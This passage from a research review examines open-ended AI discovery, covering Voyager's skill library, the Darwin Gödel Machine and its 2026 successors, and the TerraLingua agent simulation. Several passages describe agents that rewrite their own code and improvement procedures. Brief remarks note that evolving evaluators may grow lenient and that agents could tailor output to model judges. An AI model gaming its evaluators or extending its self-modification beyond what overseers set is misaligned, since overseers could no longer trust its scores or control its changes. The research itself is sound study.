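The main weakness of this argument is that no single system produced the sequence. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, OpenAI's models and Claude Fable came from several teams at competing companies, which kept replacing their models with better ones. People also selected problems, connected systems, corrected faulty tests and interpreted the answers. If the system includes all those people, it is probably open-ended, but mathematics was already open-ended before people used AI for it. The results show that AI has become a very productive part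 of that larger process.

Success in mathematics may also not carry over to fields that lack an easy and reliable way to check results. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope because a computer cannot score them. Experts or a proof checker can usually catch a false proof, but it can take years to recognize a poor research question.

A direct test would keep one model fixed, give it no list of problems and let it work for a long time with access to its earlier results. Mathematicians would rate the importance of its results and of human work from the same period, without knowing which were which. If the ratings stayed high and important results were as frequent in the last month as in the first, that would be strong evidence that the system itself can sustain discovery.

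## Keeping discoveries and building on them

A model that worked alone for months would gain little from its good results if it lost them at the end of each session. Claude, for example, did not remember its own work on the Jacobian conjecture. To build on a discovery, a system has to keep it in a form that can be found, used and changed later.

### Human culture as the positive case

In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) argue that human culture is open-ended, as biological evolution appears to be. They define culture as information that individuals learn from others. This information spreads more freely than genes. A person can learn from any number of people, including peers, and can improve a technique and teach the new version within one lifetime.

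Cultural change is cumulative if a population modifies what its members learn from one another and retains the modifications. For example, people who throw rocks at fish might tie a fibre to the rock so they can pull it back. Others copy this, and someone later joins several fibres into a net. Change is non-cumulative if modifications disappear, perhaps because nobody else can copy them. According to one theory, this is true of most ape traditions. A chimpanzee that sees others fishing for termites with blades of grass may pay more attention to termites and grass, but it works out the technique for itself.

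Borg and colleagues don't require cumulative changes to be improvements, since a population can also retain useless or harmful ones. They also separate two patterns of growth:

- *Tall evolution* builds on an existing tradition. A stick for hitting fish becomes a sharpened stick, then a long spear, then a spear with a stone tip.
- *Wide evolution* adds separate traditions. Chimpanzees use grass to catch termites, sticks to reach distant objects and branches to scoop algae from water, and none of these techniques depends on another.

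Traditions can also combine. A car uses both the low friction of wheels and the energy from burning fuel.

According to Borg and colleagues, human culture appears to be the only culture that is cumulative and has no evident limit. It became so over hundreds of thousands of years, or perhaps a few million, as people got better at copying know-how, and probably also through language and teaching. Borg and colleagues think open-ended evolution needs both tall and wide growth, but they do not treat either as proof of it.

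An AI system can store its discoveries in an external library, in the code that controls an agent, or in the weights of its underlying model.

### A library of skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's situation and writes a program to carry it out. Voyager runs the program and returns any errors to GPT-4, which has up to four rounds to get the program right. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager stores the program in a skill library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description.

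For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant skills from its library and includes them in the prompt. A new program can use older skills as parts, so the skills can become more complex as well as more numerous.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Without the library, its discoveries tended to level off in the later stages. The full version made a diamond tool in one of three runs and the version without the library made one in none, but these are too few runs to show much. A better test of the library was to put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and ask for items it had not made before. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts.

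| Item requested | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the library mainly made it faster. The skills Voyager had written also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts with them and in none without them.

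Other parts of Voyager mattered at least as much. Replacing its chosen tasks with random ones reduced the number of items it found by 93 percent, and removing the check for success reduced it by 73 percent. The check still made mistakes, such as sometimes failing to recognise that an agent carrying spider string had beaten a spider.

Minecraft also limits what the result can show about open-endedness, because the game has a fixed set of items and GPT-4's training data already included a great deal about it. Voyager added new programs to its library, but most of what they achieved was already familiar to human players.

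Later agents also accumulate or revise tools. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extends Voyager's design to information other than text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. This makes the boundary between an agent's library and its code less clear.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing and kept an archive of many versions of the program.

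The program is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other viewed or overwrote whole files. The system then repeated these steps:

1. It picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a child agent.
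4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it faces 50 more, and the best agents face a larger set.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to a weight that depends on α, the share of tasks it solves, and *n*, the number of working children it already has:

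weight = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Suppose the archive contains three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The rule favors B over the higher-scoring A because A has already had several chances to produce something better. C can still become a parent, in case its design turns out to be a stepping stone.

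Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix problems in existing Python projects. Polyglot covers several programming languages and mostly requires new code in a single file. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot set. Among other changes, the agents added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best solution.

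The comparison below uses smaller sets of tasks, on which the first agent scored 20 percent for SWE-bench and 14 percent for Polyglot.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

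Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change handicapped everything after it. Self-improvement contributed less, since a version that kept the original agent unchanged still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench. Choosing only the best agent as parent reduced the gains about as much as removing self-improvement, which supports the stepping-stone argument. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage also included two drops in score.

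The full system averaged 40.7 percent over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is larger than the usual variation between runs.

Some of the improvements worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved for SWE-bench scored 59.5 percent and the original agent scored 19 percent. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the Polyglot agent two different models, it gained only a little over one percentage point with each. Some of its accumulated changes evidently suited only the model used in its tests.

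The system could not change its language model, its tests, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Human researchers also wrote the procedure that turned test results into a proposal for the next feature. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether the system would keep improving in a longer run.

### Successors in 2026

Several newer systems relax one of these limits. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite the procedure that generates improvements. In the original system, getting better at programming also made an agent better at editing itself, because both are programming tasks. Getting better at reviewing papers or writing poetry wouldn't have this effect. The new system, DGM-Hyperagents, therefore uses a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes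 improvements, and the agent can edit both.

The newer system matched the earlier system's gains on Polyglot and improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It also invented ways to track its performance and keep a lasting memory of earlier attempts. After evolving on the paper and robot tasks, it was better at producing agents to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of this benefit came from the improvement procedure, not from the agents that did the original tasks. This is good evidence that a system can retain better ways of searching as well as better solutions. However, the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents were still fixed. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

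In the Darwin Gödel Machine, as in most biological inheritance, a discovery on one branch does not spread to others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which discoveries can pass between branches, more as they do in culture. The system selects two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve unusual combinations of tasks. Each parent receives the other's code changes, failures and records of work before modifying itself.

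The best agent solved 71.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 percent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 percent. Weng and colleagues switched both systems to a stronger language model partway through, which may explain much of the rise during each run. Because both systems switched at the same point, the difference between them is better evidence that sharing helped.

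The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes, chooses parents by estimating how productive each agent's whole line of descendants will be. Scoring agents individually can overlook good parents, because an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves its evaluators along with the agents they score, but keeps the evaluators fixed during each stage of the search so that scores within a stage are comparable. Its agents did better on two programming benchmarks than those of an earlier system. The method also improved the writing of papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. An evolving evaluator could let a system pursue goals that nobody specified at the start. But it also makes progress harder to establish, because a higher score in a later stage may only mean that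 the evaluator has become more lenient. Researchers would need to keep old evaluators or use human judges for comparison.

### The model's weights

A skill in a library is useful only if the agent retrieves it and the model can apply it. Training can instead change the model's own abilities. A lesson stored in the weights needs no retrieval, but it is harder for people to inspect or remove than a piece of code. Training on new material can also damage older abilities, known as catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues presented Voyager's library as a way to reduce this forgetting.

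Models learn from their own successes during reinforcement learning, and *Hyperagents* lists several systems that update a model's weights with data the model generated or with the results of its interactions. In most cases, though, people decide when training starts and what it rewards, and the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Voyager, the Darwin Gödel Machine and DGM-Hyperagents all use frozen models. Zhang and colleagues imagine a future Darwin Gödel Machine that rewrites its own training program, but they did not attempt this because training a large model takes so much computation.

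In 2026, an agent's lasting discoveries are usually stored in files outside the model. *TerraLingua* (2026) makes the same observation about most deployed agents and tests what a population of agents can accumulate this way.

### TerraLingua

TerraLingua is a simulated world built by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid that wraps around at the edges. Each agent is controlled by a language model with 32 billion parameters. Agents can move, eat, send messages, give or steal energy, and reproduce. They lose one unit of energy each time step and die when they run out, or after 100 steps at most. Offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with random changes, but not its memories.

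Agents can also write short texts, which the researchers call artifacts and this section calls notes, and leave them on the grid. Another agent that reaches the same square can read the note, edit it, destroy it or carry it away. A note can last indefinitely, so an agent can learn from agents that died long before.

In the main condition, Core, food was scarce and agents were prompted to choose their own goals. They saw only their current surroundings and a short memory of their own. Seven other conditions varied this set-up. Each condition had five runs, each starting with 20 agents and lasting up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans. The table gives averages for Core and five of the other conditions.

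| Condition | Difference from Core | Length of run in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Long Memory | Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| No Motivation | The prompt gives only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |
| Inert | Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
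| Abundance | Food is plentiful and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |

The remaining conditions removed the personality traits or charged 10 units of energy for each note.

Runs ended early only when the population died out, so the averages show that all six conditions had at least one extinction. Creative populations wrote the most notes per agent but lasted little longer than a single lifespan, because the agents neglected to eat and reproduce. Plentiful food didn't prevent early extinction. The researchers attribute the early extinctions in Abundance and Long Memory to the longer record of past steps, which may have made it harder for the model to decide well.

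One agent left notes as markers to find its way around, and others later used them to locate food. Agents combined earlier notes into survival guides and wrote rules for sharing energy. Late in one run, some notes contained orders for all agents to report to a "command hub", and others contained manifestos for freedom written in response. On average, 41 percent of the agents in a note's community read it, compared with 6 percent of agents outside the community.

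### How much the notes accumulated

To trace how notes built on one another, the researchers had a language model examine what each note's author had seen and remembered, and identify the earlier notes that influenced the new one. A note's depth is the length of its longest chain of ancestors, and it measures tall evolution. The deepest chain in a run averaged 175 notes in Core, 152 in No Motivation, 102 in Abundance and 51 in Inert.

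Inert runs lasted longest but had the shallowest chains, which is good evidence that access to earlier notes helped agents build on them. The evidence against longer memories is weaker. The researchers conclude that longer memories did not improve cultural development, and they did reduce survival and the number of notes per agent. But Long Memory had even deeper chains than Core, averaging 200, in runs less than half as long, so longer memories don't seem to have prevented accumulation.

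The researchers also measured novelty and complexity. A language model scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing the note with all earlier ones in the run. The complexity score combined four properties of the text: how large it was after compression, how rare its words were, how unpredictable it was to an older language model, and how deeply its sentences were nested.

| Condition | Notes with novelty above 4.2 | Average complexity |
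|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Creative | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Abundance | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Notes cost energy | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Inert | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Most notes in every condition scored zero for novelty. The Abundance condition had about five times Core's share of highly novel notes, but its chains were shallower and its notes less complex. The researchers therefore argue that novelty is evidence of open-endedness only when it comes with persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity. They consider Core the best example of open-ended cultural evolution in their experiments.

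The complexity score, however, is a doubtful sign of accumulation. It was highest in the Creative condition, where populations died out after about 108 steps, and agents asked to be creative may just write longer and more ornate text. Depth is also a doubtful sign, because a chain of 175 notes could consist largely of small edits, whereas each step from a stick to a stone-tipped spear changes what its user can do. TerraLingua's notes can change what agents believe and how they cooperate, but they cannot become tools that act on the world. The TerraLingua paper suggests allowing notes that contain working code, so that a discovery could make new physical actions possible.

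TerraLingua shows that language-model agents can preserve and extend written knowledge over many generations. It used five runs per condition and a limit of 3,000 steps, so it can't show that the agents would continue to do so.

Few other simulations test this directly. *TerraLingua* cites one in which language-model agents must gather resources and can die but leave no lasting notes. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Nisioti and colleagues in which groups of language models innovated most when each agent was connected to only some of the others. The systems that share everything might therefore lose variety as they grow, but Weng's groups of two were too small to test this.

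### Whether a language model can judge novelty

A run of TerraLingua can produce thousands of notes, too many for people to read closely, so most of these results rely on analysis by language models. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score novelty and Claude Haiku 4.5 to trace ancestry. Neither model's output affected the simulation, so the agents could not learn to tailor their notes to the models. Systems such as OMNI lack this protection because a model's evaluations steer the search.

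Claude scored each note five times, and the researchers averaged the results. Averaging reduces random variation but cannot correct an error that Claude makes every time. A high score can also reflect how early a note appeared more than how inventive it was. For example, "Hello, I'm alive!" received the maximum of 5 under the scoring rules because it was among the first notes in its run.

Another note described an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 units of energy. It scored 4, the level for a substantially new idea, mechanism or purpose. But notes cannot transfer energy, so the hub did nothing. Claude scored the idea as written, not its effect on the agents. To measure adaptive novelty, researchers would have to check whether agents who read a note survived longer or found more food than those who did not.

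The ancestry results may include false links. Agents in Inert could not read any notes, yet the deepest chains Haiku found there averaged 51 notes. Some of these links may be real, since agents could pass on ideas by message and remember their own earlier notes. Others may be coincidences, because language models often write similar things in similar situations. An observer trained on much of the same text could mistake this resemblance for influence.

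The TerraLingua researchers planned a comparison with human assessments, which can reveal such errors if people judge the same notes without seeing the model's answers. Researchers could also measure false ancestry directly by mixing in notes from a separate run, which cannot have influenced the agents, and counting how often the observer names one of those notes as an ancestor. This is similar to using a neutral shadow to measure the effects of chance.
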